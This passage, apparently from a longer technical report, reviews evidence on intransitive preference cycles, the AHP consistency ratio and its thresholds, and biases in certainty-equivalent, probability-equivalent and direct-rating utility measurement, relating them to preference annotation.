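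Even if some cycles are real, Tversky's rule, the lexicographic semiorder, may not be their cause. Birnbaum describes an experiment in which 95% of participants preferred a 5% chance of $4.25 (otherwise $3.25) to a 5% chance of $7.25 (otherwise $1.25). When both chances rose to 95%, only 7% preferred the $4.25 gamble. People using Tversky's rule should ignore a chance that is the same for both gambles, so raising both equally should not change their choice. Birnbaum suspects that any real cycles in Tversky's experiment came from discs that looked identical, a perceptual problem that would not carry over to written responses.

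### Later tests

Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, reanalysed seven earlier experiments and ran a new one under time pressure. They compared how well competing models explained each person's choices. Most people were transitive, but different models of variation fitted different people. The type of model that fitted a person stayed largely stable across conditions. These differences between people are a reason not to assume one noise model for all annotators.

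*Predictably Intransitive Preferences* (Pogrebna and Butler, 2018) studied gambles more likely to produce cycles, in which each option will probably pay more than the next, and the last will probably pay more than the first. For example, suppose gamble A pays $2, $4 or $9 with equal chances, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7. All three are worth $5 on average, but A pays more than B, B more than C, and C more than A, each with probability 5/9. Anyone who always picks the gamble that will probably pay more will have a stable cycle.

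Pogrebna and Butler reported evidence of cyclic preferences, though they did not commit to which direction the cycles would take. Birnbaum reanalysed their data in 2020, and researchers still disagree about what he found. In *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, Butler considers the results generally supportive. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) cite Birnbaum as arguing that changing preferences and errors could explain the choices.

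Studies using true-and-error models have mostly found few cycles. *Risky decision making* (2016) used gambles where one option was better than another in every respect, but this was easy to miss in one of the three comparisons. People who noticed it only in the two easy comparisons would have a cycle. Many participants chose the worse gamble in the hard comparison, but very few, if any, had truly cyclic preferences. *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) had 220 participants judge each problem four times and found about 3% violations of transitivity.

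Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times and reached the opposite conclusion. People tend to answer slowly when two options seem nearly equal, which is also when noise is most likely to change the answer. A cycle of only fast choices is therefore hard to blame on noise. In two existing datasets, 54% and 90% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity consisted only of fast choices. This was a rough first count, but they report that their stricter formal method also found a substantial share of true cycles. The most common ones resembled Tversky's: people accepted a series of small trade-offs but reversed their preference when the trade-offs were combined.

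Applying this method to crowdsourced annotation without other checks would be risky. A fast answer in a laboratory may mean the choice was easy, but in Wu and colleagues' media tests, the participants who got easy pairs wrong also answered faster by the end.

### How often to repeat a pair

A cycle seen once is probably a slip. Suppose that 3% of annotators have a true cycle among three responses, which is in line with Birnbaum's 2023 figure, and that everyone answers wrongly 10% of the time. The table shows what to expect from 1,000 annotators who judge all three pairs once, twice or three times:

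| Same cycle in every round | Annotators with a true cycle | Transitive annotators | Share with a true cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 22 | 87 | 20% |
| 2 rounds | 16 | 6 | 71% |
| 3 rounds | 12 | fewer than 1 | 96% |

Three rounds look sufficient here only under the assumption that errors are equally rare on every pair. If an annotator is certain about two pairs and chooses at random on the third, the same cycle appears three times in a row with probability 1/8.

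An analyst who makes no assumptions about error rates has to show that the annotator chooses in the direction of the cycle more than half the time on each of the three pairs. The next table uses a 5% significance test on each pair and assumes the analyst predicted the cycle in advance. The last three columns give the chance of detecting a true cycle, depending on how reliably the annotator follows it.

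| Repetitions per pair | Answers needed on each pair | Follows it 90% of the time | 80% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 21% | 4% | under 1% |
| 10 | 9 | 40% | 5% | under 1% |
| 20 | 15 | 97% | 52% | 7% |
| 40 | 26 | over 99% | 98% | 53% |

Tversky's 20 repetitions are thus about the minimum needed to detect a strong cycle, and detecting a weaker one takes 40 or more. An analyst who searches many triads for a cycle, instead of predicting one in advance, needs even stronger evidence.

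These counts rule out noise around a fixed order, but not switching between orders. Any transitive order agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so we can rule out switching only if the annotator follows the cycle on clearly more than two-thirds of all choices. With 20 repetitions per pair, that means at least 47 out of 60.

Few annotation projects could ask one person for 60 judgments of the same three responses. The annotator would also remember the responses much better than Tversky's participants remembered his discs. A more realistic approach is to estimate how common cycles are across many annotators, by showing each annotator every pair in a triad twice and using the reversals to estimate error rates. This requires recording who gave each answer and in which round.

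## The consistency ratio in the analytic hierarchy process

Unlike a count of cycles, the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, accounts for how strong each preference is.

The respondent compares every pair of items and picks a phrase for each, from "equally preferable" to "absolutely more preferable". The method converts the phrase into a number from 1 to 9 and treats it as a ratio, so 3 means that one item is worth three times as much as the other. Suppose a respondent says that A is 3 times B, B is 3 times C, and A is 5 times C. The analyst enters these answers in a table, along with their reciprocals (if A is 3 times B, then B is 1/3 of A):

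| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

This table is a reciprocal matrix. *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, 1999) explains how to turn it into a weight for each item. If the answers were perfectly consistent, every entry would be a ratio of two weights, such as w_A/w_B. Multiplying each entry in row A by its column's weight and adding the results would then give 3w_A, and the other rows would give 3w_B and 3w_C. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the analyst looks for weights that the matrix multiplies by some common number λ instead of 3. The largest such λ is the principal eigenvalue, λ_max, and the corresponding weights form the principal eigenvector. Here, the weights are 0.64 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.10 for C.

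With n items, λ_max equals n if the answers are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise. The consistency index (CI) is

CI = (λ_max − n)/(n − 1).

The random index (RI) is the average CI of matrices filled with random answers, and the consistency ratio (CR) is CI/RI. *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* (Obata and Shiraishi, 2026) lists random indices of 0.58 for three items, 0.90 for four and 1.12 for five. Saaty's rule is to accept a matrix if its CR is at most 0.10.

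### What the ratio misses

With three items, we can calculate the ratio by hand. Let r be the value of A over C implied by the other two answers, divided by the value the respondent gave. In the example, r = 3 × 3/5 = 1.8. Then

λ_max = 1 + r^(1/3) + r^(−1/3).

The table applies this to five respondents, using RI = 0.58:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | r | λ_max | CR | Verdict | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
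| 3 | 3 | 5 | 1.8 | 3.039 | 0.03 | passes | A, B, C |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.136 | 0.12 | fails | A, B, C |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3.561 | 0.48 | fails | A, B, C |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1/1.2 | 1.73 | 3.033 | 0.03 | passes | cycle |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 8 | 3.5 | 0.43 | fails | cycle |

The first three respondents rank the items in the same order, but two of them fail the consistency check. The third might have strong preferences. If A is 9 times B and B is 9 times C, then A should be 81 times C, but the scale stops at 9. The third respondent scores worse than the last one, whose preferences form a cycle.

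The fourth respondent also has a cycle but passes with the best score in the table. This is possible because the ratio depends only on r, which doesn't show whether each answer favours the first item or the second. Passing makes some sense if the analyst only wants weights. The answers are close to "all three are equal", which would be perfectly consistent, and the weights come out at one third each. But an analyst who wants to know whether preferences are transitive would miss the cycle from the ratio alone.

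The standard scale has no 1.2, and the mildest three-item cycle it allows, shown in the last row, fails. With more items, a set of judgments that contains a cycle can pass if the other answers are consistent. Suppose A, B and C form the same cycle of 2s, and the respondent also judges each of them to be 2 times D and 4 times E, and D to be 2 times E. Then λ_max is 5.31 and the consistency ratio is 0.07, which passes.

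Kwiesielewicz and Van-Uden showed that a matrix can pass the consistency test and still be contradictory, and proposed a separate algorithm to check for contradictions (*Problem of inconsistent and contradictory judgements in pairwise comparison method*, 2002; journal version, *Inconsistent and contradictory judgements in pairwise comparison method*, 2004). *An Overview and Comparison of Axiomatization Structures Regarding Inconsistency Indices' Properties* (2024) distinguishes ordinal inconsistency, which concerns the order of the items, from cardinal inconsistency, which concerns the numbers. A cycle always makes the numbers inconsistent, so a consistency ratio of exactly zero rules out cycles, but a ratio of 0.07 does not.

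A consistency ratio of exactly zero is rare. Obata and Shiraishi note that only 343 of the 24,137,569 possible four-item matrices on the standard scale are perfectly consistent. *User needs elicitation via analytic hierarchy process (AHP)* points out that some inconsistency comes from the scale itself, because whole numbers with an upper limit can't express every ratio.

### Where the 0.10 rule comes from

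Saaty first applied a limit of 0.1 to the consistency index, a choice that Obata and Shiraishi describe as having no theoretical basis. He later applied the same limit to the consistency ratio instead, to allow for the number of items. According to *Inconsistency Ratio*, a help page for Comparion, which is software that implements the method, Saaty chose the number because he thought people need some inconsistency to learn new things but should be about ten times more consistent than inconsistent. This is a reason to tolerate a little inconsistency, but it doesn't show that 0.1 separates good answers from bad ones.

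*Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning* (2025) calls the thresholds arbitrary. It gives a limit of 0.05 for three or four items and 0.10 for larger matrices, but accounts of the method differ on these limits. The random index varies too. *Analytic Hierarchy Process for Survey Data in R*, the guide to the ahpsurvey software package, gives 0.525 for three items, based on 500,000 simulated matrices. Someone who judges A to be 2 times B, B to be 4 times C, and A to be 3 times C has a consistency ratio of 0.093 with the older index and 0.103 with this one, so whether these answers pass a 0.10 limit depends on which index the software uses.

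Critics also doubt that one limit can suit matrices of every size. Vargas (2001), in *Probabilistic Considerations of the Consistency Index in Reciprocal Matrices*, simulated 100,000 random matrices of each size and found that 22% passed with three items, 3.6% with four and 0.3% with five. Vargas also reports an earlier objection by Golden and Wang that the rule is too strict for more than three items. *On Axiomatization of Inconsistency Indicators for Pairwise Comparisons* (2013) quotes a different objection from a simulation study, which is that as matrices grow, fewer pass, but those that do contain more and more contradictory judgments.

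Obata and Shiraishi suggest a way to make the index comparable across matrices of different sizes. If an analyst removes each item in turn and recalculates the index, the average of the results should equal the index for the whole matrix. An index that averages r + 1/r − 2 over all triads has this property. But it still depends only on r, so it also scores the mild cycle in the table as more consistent than any of the three transitive respondents.

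Vargas defends the rule by arguing that people don't answer at random, so how often random matrices pass is irrelevant. One of his examples, with eight items, has a consistency ratio of 0.379. Random answers would produce a ratio this low less than 1% of the time, yet the matrix exceeds Saaty's 10% limit. Vargas sees no contradiction, because the rule sets an acceptable level of inconsistency and isn't a test for randomness. He concludes that 10% is "just right", but his simulations don't show that answers below the limit lead to better decisions than answers slightly above it.

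Saaty defended the measure by its purpose. He wanted the method to allow inconsistency, because redundant judgments can improve the result. He also wanted it to measure inconsistency, so that decision makers could improve their judgments and understand the problem better. On this view, a failed consistency check is a reason to talk to the respondent.

### Asking the respondent again

When a matrix fails the consistency check in a facilitated session, the analyst needs to know which answer to ask about. To find it, the ahpsurvey guide compares each answer with the ratio implied by the final weights. In one of Saaty's examples, a respondent choosing a city rates family as 5 times as important as culture, but the weights imply 2.8 times. This is the largest discrepancy among the ten answers, so it would be a sensible place to start.

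With only three items, the calculation can't identify which answer is causing the inconsistency. For the respondent who answered 3, 3 and 3, the weights imply 2.1 for A over B, 2.1 for B over C and 4.3 for A over C, so every answer is off by the same factor of 1.44. If the respondent changes A over C from 3 to 5, the consistency ratio falls to 0.03 and A's weight is 0.64. If they instead change both of the other answers from 3 to 2, the ratio falls to 0.01 and A's weight is 0.54. Only the respondent can say which revision is closer to what they meant.

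Analysts can ask experts to revise inconsistent answers only a few times. For *Strategic equity compensation*, researchers visited experts in person to explain the method, then phoned any expert whose answers clearly contradicted each other to ask for a second response. The study cites advice to stop after two or three repetitions because experts tire and stop responding. *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold* (2013) calculates the smallest number of answers that would have to change for the matrix to pass, which can help keep such reviews short.

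Respondents who are asked to revise their answers may also start aiming for a low consistency ratio. Pascoe (2022), in *A Simplified Algorithm for Dealing with Inconsistencies Using the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, describes this from experience with groups involved in managing coasts and fisheries. Some participants thought the analyst was pushing them towards a predetermined result, and some took offence at being called inconsistent. Others treated revision as a game and tried to get the best score. They often moved their answers towards "equal", which works because someone who answers "equal" to everything has a ratio of zero. A low ratio after revision may therefore mean that respondents have thought harder, or that they have stopped reporting their preferences.

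### Online surveys

This conversation is usually not possible in an online survey. Pascoe lists pass rates from four earlier surveys, by Tozer and Stokes, Hummel and colleagues, Marre and colleagues, and Sara and colleagues, and adds a survey of 1,414 coastal residents in New South Wales. *Evaluating preferences for colorectal cancer screening in individuals under age 50* (Hyams, Golden and colleagues, 2021) used the method on Mechanical Turk.

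| Survey | Limit on the consistency ratio | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tozer and Stokes | 0.1 | 25% |
| Hummel and colleagues | 0.3 | 26% |
| Hyams and colleagues | 0.18 | 44% |
| Coastal residents (Pascoe) | 0.1, using a related index | 45% |
| Marre and colleagues, general public | not given | 64% |
| Sara and colleagues | 0.2 | 67% |

The surveys differ in their questions and consistency limits, so the ranking means little, but in four of the six samples most people failed the consistency check. Experts fail it too. *Examining the differences between information professional groups in perceiving information ethics* reports removing 17 of 52 questionnaires for inconsistency above 0.1.

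The pass rates may also overstate how consistent the respondents were. About 20% of the coastal residents answered "equal" to every comparison, which passes automatically, and they make up almost half of the 45% who passed. Some may have valued all four types of coast equally, and others may have been clicking through the survey.

Most researchers exclude participants who fail the consistency check, which can change who the sample represents. Hyams and colleagues kept 247 of their 556 participants. Those excluded had slightly lower health literacy on average and were more often white (87% against 80%). Among those who remained, participants with lower health literacy were more likely to favour CT colonography, a scan of the bowel, over the other two tests, so the exclusions may have made the scan look less popular than it was. Passing the check also didn't guarantee a meaningful result, because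 only about 60% of participants chose the test their weights favoured when asked directly.

### Automatic repair

Pascoe proposes changing the answers instead of discarding the respondent. His algorithm assumes that inconsistent respondents meant to be consistent but chose a wrong number. It works as follows:

1. For each answer, calculate the value implied by the others, within the limits of the scale.
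2. Square the difference between the implied value and the answer, and divide by the answer.
3. Replace the answer with the largest result by its implied value.
4. Recalculate the consistency ratio, and repeat if it is still too high.

Suppose A is 4 times B, B is 5 times C, and A is 6 times C. The implied values are 1.2, 1.5 and 9 (the last would be 20 without the limit), and the results of step 2 are 1.96, 2.45 and 1.5. B over C has the largest result, so the algorithm changes it from 5 to 1.5, which makes the matrix perfectly consistent. But without the limit, each answer differs from its implied value by the same factor of 3.3. The algorithm uses the formula in step 2 to select which answer to change, without evidence about which one was the mistake.

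The choice of which answer to change matters more when the answers form a cycle. In another of Pascoe's examples, A is 4 times B, B is 5 times C, and C is 5 times A. The algorithm changes the last answer to make A 9 times C, which reverses the respondent's preference. A's weight rises from 0.31 to 0.71, and A moves from last place to first. Reversing either of the other two answers would also have removed the cycle, but each would have put a different item first.

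When Pascoe applied the algorithm to the coastal survey, every matrix passed within eight rounds. The median weights hardly moved, and about 58% of respondents kept the same ranking of the four types of coast. He concludes that in most cases repair doesn't substantially alter individual preferences. However, the 58% must include the 45% who had already passed, since the algorithm leaves their answers alone. Of the other 55% of respondents, whose answers it changed, only about a quarter (13% of the total) kept their ranking. The stable medians suggest that changes in different directions cancelled out. That may be acceptable in a survey of group priorities, but not when the aim is to learn what each person prefers.

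Pascoe argues that the original rankings from respondents whose answers contained cycles were probably spurious, and that the revised rankings use all of a respondent's answers. He also cites simulations by Finan and Hurley in which adjusting matrices made the resulting scores more reliable. But he acknowledges that one can't be sure a revised ranking is better without asking the respondent.

### Why A-or-B labels can't fill the matrix

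An ordinary preference label records that an annotator chose A over B, without a ratio. A developer could enter the same number for every win, but the number would then decide who passes. With three responses, the consistency ratios would be:

| Number entered for each win | Transitive annotator | Annotator with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1.15 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 6.13 |

If a win counts as 2, every transitive annotator passes, and if it counts as 3, they all fail. The calculation only distinguishes transitive answers from cycles. Counting circular triads does the same without an arbitrary number. Labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" contain more information, and Saaty's scale also turns phrases into numbers, but the result would still depend on the numbers the developer assigned.

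Repeated choices could in principle supply ratios. In the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply as Saaty's ratios do. If an annotator chooses A over B with odds of 3 to 1, and B over C with odds of 3 to 1, they should choose A over C with odds of 9 to 1. But estimating these odds for one person would take dozens of judgments of each pair, and the ratios would describe how reliably the annotator chooses A, not how many times better they think it is.

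The consistency ratio also can't detect inconsistency in datasets with one pair of responses per prompt, because a single answer can't contradict anything. Two comparisons among three responses aren't enough either, because some value for the missing answer always makes the matrix perfectly consistent. *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (2021) extends the 10% rule to matrices with missing answers, but the comparisons must still form at least one closed loop, and the same annotator must make all of them.

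Scoring each response separately can't reveal inconsistency either, because ratios calculated from one set of scores always agree with each other. If an annotator gives three responses scores of 8, 4 and 2, the first is rated twice the second, the second twice the third, and the first four times the third, as consistency requires. To use the consistency ratio, a project would have to ask each annotator for a separate ratio judgment on every pair.

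## Measuring one utility by certainty equivalents, probability equivalents and direct ratings

Although a single set of scores can't be inconsistent on its own, it can conflict with the same person's answers to a different kind of question. Decision analysts found such conflicts when they measured utility, a number for how good an outcome is to a particular person. Several methods that should have given the same number gave different ones.

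### Three ways to value $80

Suppose an analyst wants to measure a respondent's utility for $80 on a scale where $0 has a utility of 0 and $200 has a utility of 1.

The certainty equivalent method fixes a gamble and asks for a sure amount. The analyst asks which sure amount would be exactly as good as a 50% chance of $200 and otherwise nothing, and the respondent says $80. Expected utility theory values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results, so

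U($80) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

The probability equivalent method fixes the sure amount and asks for a chance. The analyst offers $80 for sure and asks what chance p of winning $200 would be exactly as good. Now

U($80) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

The respondent's first answer put this utility at 0.5, so the second answer has to be 50%. If the respondent asks for a 70% chance instead, the two answers contradict each other.

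In direct rating, the respondent places $80 on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 100 ($200), with no gamble involved. Expected utility theory doesn't require this rating to be 50, even if the respondent values $80 the same as an even chance of $200. They might feel that $80 is only 40% as good as $200 but accept it in place of the gamble because they dislike risk. Economists have traditionally distinguished utility measured by ratings from utility measured by gambles for this reason. A mismatch between a rating and a certainty equivalent is therefore weaker evidence of a contradiction than a mismatch between a certainty equivalent and a probability equivalent.

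### Asking the same person both ways

Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1982), in *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions*, compared different people and found that they generally seem more willing to take risks when they state certainty equivalents than when they state probability equivalents. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, then tested whether the same person's answers to the two methods contradict each other.

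Their participants answered in two stages. A participant who had named $80 as the certainty equivalent of the 50% gamble would later be offered a sure $80 and asked what chance of winning would make the gamble equally attractive. Other participants answered in the reverse order. The researchers ran four experiments, covering both orders for gains and for losses.

Building the second question from the first answer makes this a demanding test of the theories, because distorted probabilities alone can't produce a mismatch between the two stages. Suppose someone treats a 50% chance as if it were 42%. Their first answer then implies that $80 has a utility of 0.42. In the second stage they still treat a 50% chance as 42%, so they should answer 50%.

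Hershey and Schoemaker found serious mismatches between certainty equivalents and probability equivalents in all four experiments. According to Morrison (1998), in *The Endowment Effect and Expected Utility*, each of the four groups answered four linked pairs of questions. Participants were less risk-averse in their certainty equivalents, whichever question came first and for both gains and losses. The difference was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 cases and ran in the same direction in the other two.

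In the example, a respondent who first says $80 would typically then ask for more than a 50% chance of $200. For losses, a respondent who first says that a 50% risk of losing $200 is as bad as losing $80 for sure would then accept only a risk below 50% in place of the sure loss.

The mismatch went in the same direction whichever method came first, but Morrison describes the typical first answer as risk-averse when participants started with the probability equivalent and risk-seeking when they started with the certainty equivalent. The size of the mismatch depended strongly on the participant's initial attitude to risk and on whether the question was about gains or losses.

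A later experiment on health gives an idea of the possible size. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, asked 65 economics students what chance of living a number of years in full health, with immediate death as the alternative, would be as good as the same number of years with certain health problems. At least a week later, the students faced the gamble they had just matched and said how many years with the health problems would be as good. They should have returned to the original number. These are the median answers for the milder of two conditions:

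| Years offered in the first session | Chance of full health given in reply | Years stated in the second session |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 58% | 17 |
| 24 | 68% | 27 |
| 38 | 72% | 42 |

The second answer was three or four years too high each time. The researchers derived both kinds of answer from a series of choices, because asking people to name an exact match is more prone to bias.

### What could cause the mismatch

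Hershey and Schoemaker first considered random error as an explanation. They showed that it can create a systematic bias when one answer is used in the next question, but that it cannot create the pattern they had found.

Their preferred explanation was a shift in the reference point, the outcome from which people count gains and losses. When the analyst offers $80 for sure, the respondent may treat the $80 as already theirs, so the gamble becomes a chance to gain another $120 or lose $80. Most people are loss-averse, meaning a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size.

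Suppose $80 really has a utility of 0.5 to the respondent, and losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. The respondent will be indifferent when

p × (1 − 0.5) = 2.25 × (1 − p) × (0.5 − 0),

which gives p = 0.69. So loss aversion alone can turn an answer of 50% into one of 69%. The certainty equivalent question offers no fixed sure amount to treat as one's own, so a respondent who counts from nothing sees only gains.

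Morrison prefers a related explanation, the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once one owns it. Under this explanation, when the certainty equivalent question presents the gamble as the respondent's own, the respondent overvalues it too and demands too much to give it up. Hershey and Schoemaker had rejected this explanation because it matched neither the size nor the pattern of their results. Morrison replied that all 16 cases went in the direction the endowment effect predicts. The dispute affects which answer to trust. If only the sure amount shifts the reference point, loss aversion biases only the probability equivalent, but if people overvalue whatever they start with, both answers are biased, in opposite directions.

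Anchoring is another possible explanation. A respondent asked for a certainty equivalent might start from the $200 prize and adjust down too little, or start from zero and adjust up too little. *Bias in Utility Assessments* (1989), a follow-up to Hershey and Schoemaker's experiments, reports that giving participants explicit anchors could change the size and direction of the bias. Participants who used shortcuts also showed significantly more bias than those who weighted outcomes by their probabilities. Hershey and Schoemaker had simulated five hypotheses, including anchoring, regret and the endowment effect, and concluded that none could explain the pattern by itself.

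Probability weighting, the tendency to treat chances as larger or smaller than they are, can make the answers to both linked questions misleading, but it can't make them disagree. If the respondent treats a 50% chance as 42%, an analyst who takes the 50% at face value will overestimate the utility of $80 even when the two answers agree.

### Correcting the answers

In an interactive session, the analyst could ask a respondent who gave a certainty equivalent of $80 and then a probability equivalent of 70% whether the $80 had started to feel like money already won. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposes a numerical correction for when such sessions are not possible.

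The correction uses prospect theory, which combines probability weighting with loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) suggested this formula for the weight that people give to a probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

They estimated a median γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, people overweight small probabilities and underweight medium and large ones. Their median estimate of the loss aversion parameter λ was 2.25. We write w⁺ for the weights on gains and w⁻ for those on losses.

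If the respondent counts from nothing, the gamble in the certainty equivalent question offers only a gain, and the corrected utility of the sure amount is

U = w⁺(p).

In the probability equivalent question, the respondent counts from the sure amount. Indifference means that the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U.

Solving for U gives

U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)).

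The table applies both formulas to the utility of $80:

| Answer | Utility of $80 under expected utility | Corrected utility |
|---|---|---|
| $80 is as good as a 50% chance | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| A 50% chance is as good as $80 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| A 60% chance is as good as $80 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| A 70% chance is as good as $80 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| A 80% chance is as good as $80 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

A respondent who answers $80 and then 70% is inconsistent under expected utility but consistent after the correction. The corrected utility of 0.42 is close to 0.40, the utility $80 would have if utility were linear up to $200. Most of this respondent's apparent risk aversion would then come from how they treat probabilities and losses rather than from how they value money.

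The correction would also create a contradiction for anyone who isn't loss-averse. A respondent who answers $80 and then 50% passes the original test perfectly, but the correction gives them two different utilities, 0.42 and 0.29.

### How far the correction closed the gap

In the 2001 experiment, the correction removed the discrepancies between certainty and probability equivalents. The 2005 experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues was less encouraging. It compared five methods, and so ten pairs of methods, for each of two health conditions and three lengths of time:

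| Analysis | Pairs of methods that still differed significantly |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 6 to 9 out of 10 |
| Prospect theory with the 1992 parameters | 4 to 7 out of 10 |
| Prospect theory with parameters fitted to the participants | 1 to 4 out of 10 |

With the 1992 parameters, the correction often went too far. For example, under expected utility, the median answers for 24 years with the milder condition give a utility of 0.68 from the probability equivalent and 0.60 from the certainty equivalent, if each extra year counts equally. After the correction, the utilities are about 0.40 and 0.46, so the gap is slightly smaller but reversed. Across the six combinations of condition and length of time, the certainty equivalent generally gave the higher utility after correction, and the difference was significant in three.

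The fitted parameters did better, but the comparison was unfair because the researchers chose them to make the methods agree and could adjust four parameters to fit only five utilities. Even so, the methods didn't agree completely.

### Avoiding the probabilities

An analyst can avoid having to correct for probability weighting by asking questions in which it cancels out. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) introduced the tradeoff method for this purpose. *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2005) used it as follows, with amounts in French francs (about six to the dollar).

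1. Offer a one-third chance of 5,000 francs, otherwise 2,000.
2. Find the amount t₁ that makes a one-third chance of t₁, otherwise 1,000, exactly as good.
3. Put t₁ in place of the 5,000 and find the next amount, t₂, in the same way.
4. Continue up to t₆.

In the first comparison, the participant accepts 1,000 francs less in the bad case in return for moving from 5,000 to t₁ in the good case. If w is the weight that the participant gives to a one-third chance, then

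w × [U(t₁) − U(5,000)] = (1 − w) × [U(2,000) − U(1,000)].

The right-hand side and w are the same at every step, so each step from one amount to the next must add the same utility, even if the analyst doesn't know w. If 5,000 francs has a utility of 0 and t₆ has a utility of 1, the amounts in between have utilities of 1/6, 2/6 and so on.

However, participants compare two gambles each time, which is harder than comparing a gamble with a sure amount. The answers are also chained, so setting t₁ too high affects every later question. McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, warned that chaining can magnify a bias as well as pass it on.

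Abdellaoui and colleagues compared this method with three others. In the strength-of-preference method, participants named an amount that felt like as big an improvement over t₁ as t₁ was over 5,000, then repeated this from each new amount. Like direct rating, this method involves no risk and no choice between options. The other two methods used certainty equivalents, one with a one-third chance of the better outcome and one with a two-thirds chance.

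Those two chances made the experiment informative because earlier studies had found that people on average treat a one-third chance about correctly but a two-thirds chance as if it were about 51%. If prospect theory is right, utilities calculated using expected utility should be correct for the one-third questions and too high for the two-thirds questions.

The researchers recruited 50 economics students, interviewed each one individually at a computer, and dropped three who gave erratic answers. All 47 remaining students completed the tradeoff and strength-of-preference questions, and the last 34 also stated certainty equivalents. The tradeoff and strength-of-preference amounts didn't differ significantly at any step (p-values between 0.118 and 0.211). For the 34 students who used every method, an analysis of variance tested whether the fitted utilities differed:

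| Methods compared | F statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Tradeoff, strength of preference, one-third certainty equivalents | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| The same plus two-thirds certainty equivalents, under expected utility | 6.39 | 0.001 |
| The same plus two-thirds certainty equivalents, under prospect theory | 0.63 | 0.6 |

The two-thirds method disagreed with the others under expected utility but agreed with them after the correction. For instance, if a sure amount is as good as a two-thirds chance of t₆ (otherwise 5,000 francs), its value is 0.67 under expected utility and 0.51 under prospect theory.

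A high p-value doesn't prove that two methods agree, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. The second row shows that 34 students were enough to detect a difference of that size, but the experiment could still have missed smaller ones. The payoffs were also hypothetical, because the researchers wanted to ask about sums too large to pay out.

Results from another method, the lottery equivalent, count against the correction. Participants compare one gamble with another instead of with a sure amount, a design McCord and de Neufville proposed to avoid the special appeal of certainty. Abdellaoui and colleagues found that their lottery equivalents partly disagreed with the other methods under expected utility, and disagreed more under prospect theory. They described these answers as noisier and suggested that people pay too much attention to probabilities when they have to state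 one. In 2005, Bleichrodt and colleagues found that the 1992 parameters made the utilities from one version of the lottery equivalent too high.

### Biases of direct rating

Direct rating avoids the problems with chances and sure amounts, but it has others. Many people avoid the ends of a scale. A respondent who uses only the range from 10 to 90 on a scale from 0 to 100 might rate an outcome worth 95 to them at 86, and one worth 5 at 14. Their ratings have the right order, but the distances between them are too small, and outcomes close to the best or worst look more moderate than they are.

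Ratings also depend on what else the respondent rates. Range-frequency theory, a standard model of this effect, treats a rating as a compromise between an item's position in the range and its rank in the set. Suppose the respondent weights the two equally. On a linear scale from $0 to $200, the position of $80 is 40 out of 100.

| Amounts in the set | Position of $80 in the range | Rank of $80, from 0 (lowest) to 100 (highest) | Rating |
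|---|---|---|---|
| $0, $20, $40, $80, $200 | 40 | 75 | 57.5 |
| $0, $80, $120, $160, $200 | 40 | 25 | 32.5 |

The respondent values $80 equally in both cases, but the rating differs by 25 points. Showing the same set again wouldn't expose the problem, because the same context would produce the same ratings. *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* (1987) reports that people's direct assessments of the outcomes of air pollution policies were quite reliable over two weeks, but the ratings might have been different alongside a different set of policies.

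### Why averaging doesn't settle the matter

Averaging the results of two methods that disagree works well when the errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel out, but the errors in these experiments mostly run in one direction. Suppose prospect theory describes the respondent correctly and the utility of $80 is 0.42. The certainty equivalent gives 0.50 and the probability equivalent gives 0.70, so the average is 0.60, which is further from 0.42 than the certainty equivalent alone. Asking a thousand similar people would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this bias.

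If Morrison's explanation is right, averaging does better. The certainty equivalent then understates the utility of $80 and the probability equivalent overstates it, so the average is closer to the truth than at least one of them. The average is correct only if the two biases are equally large. An analyst therefore needs to know the cause of the mismatch before deciding whether to average, and can't identify it from the mismatch alone.

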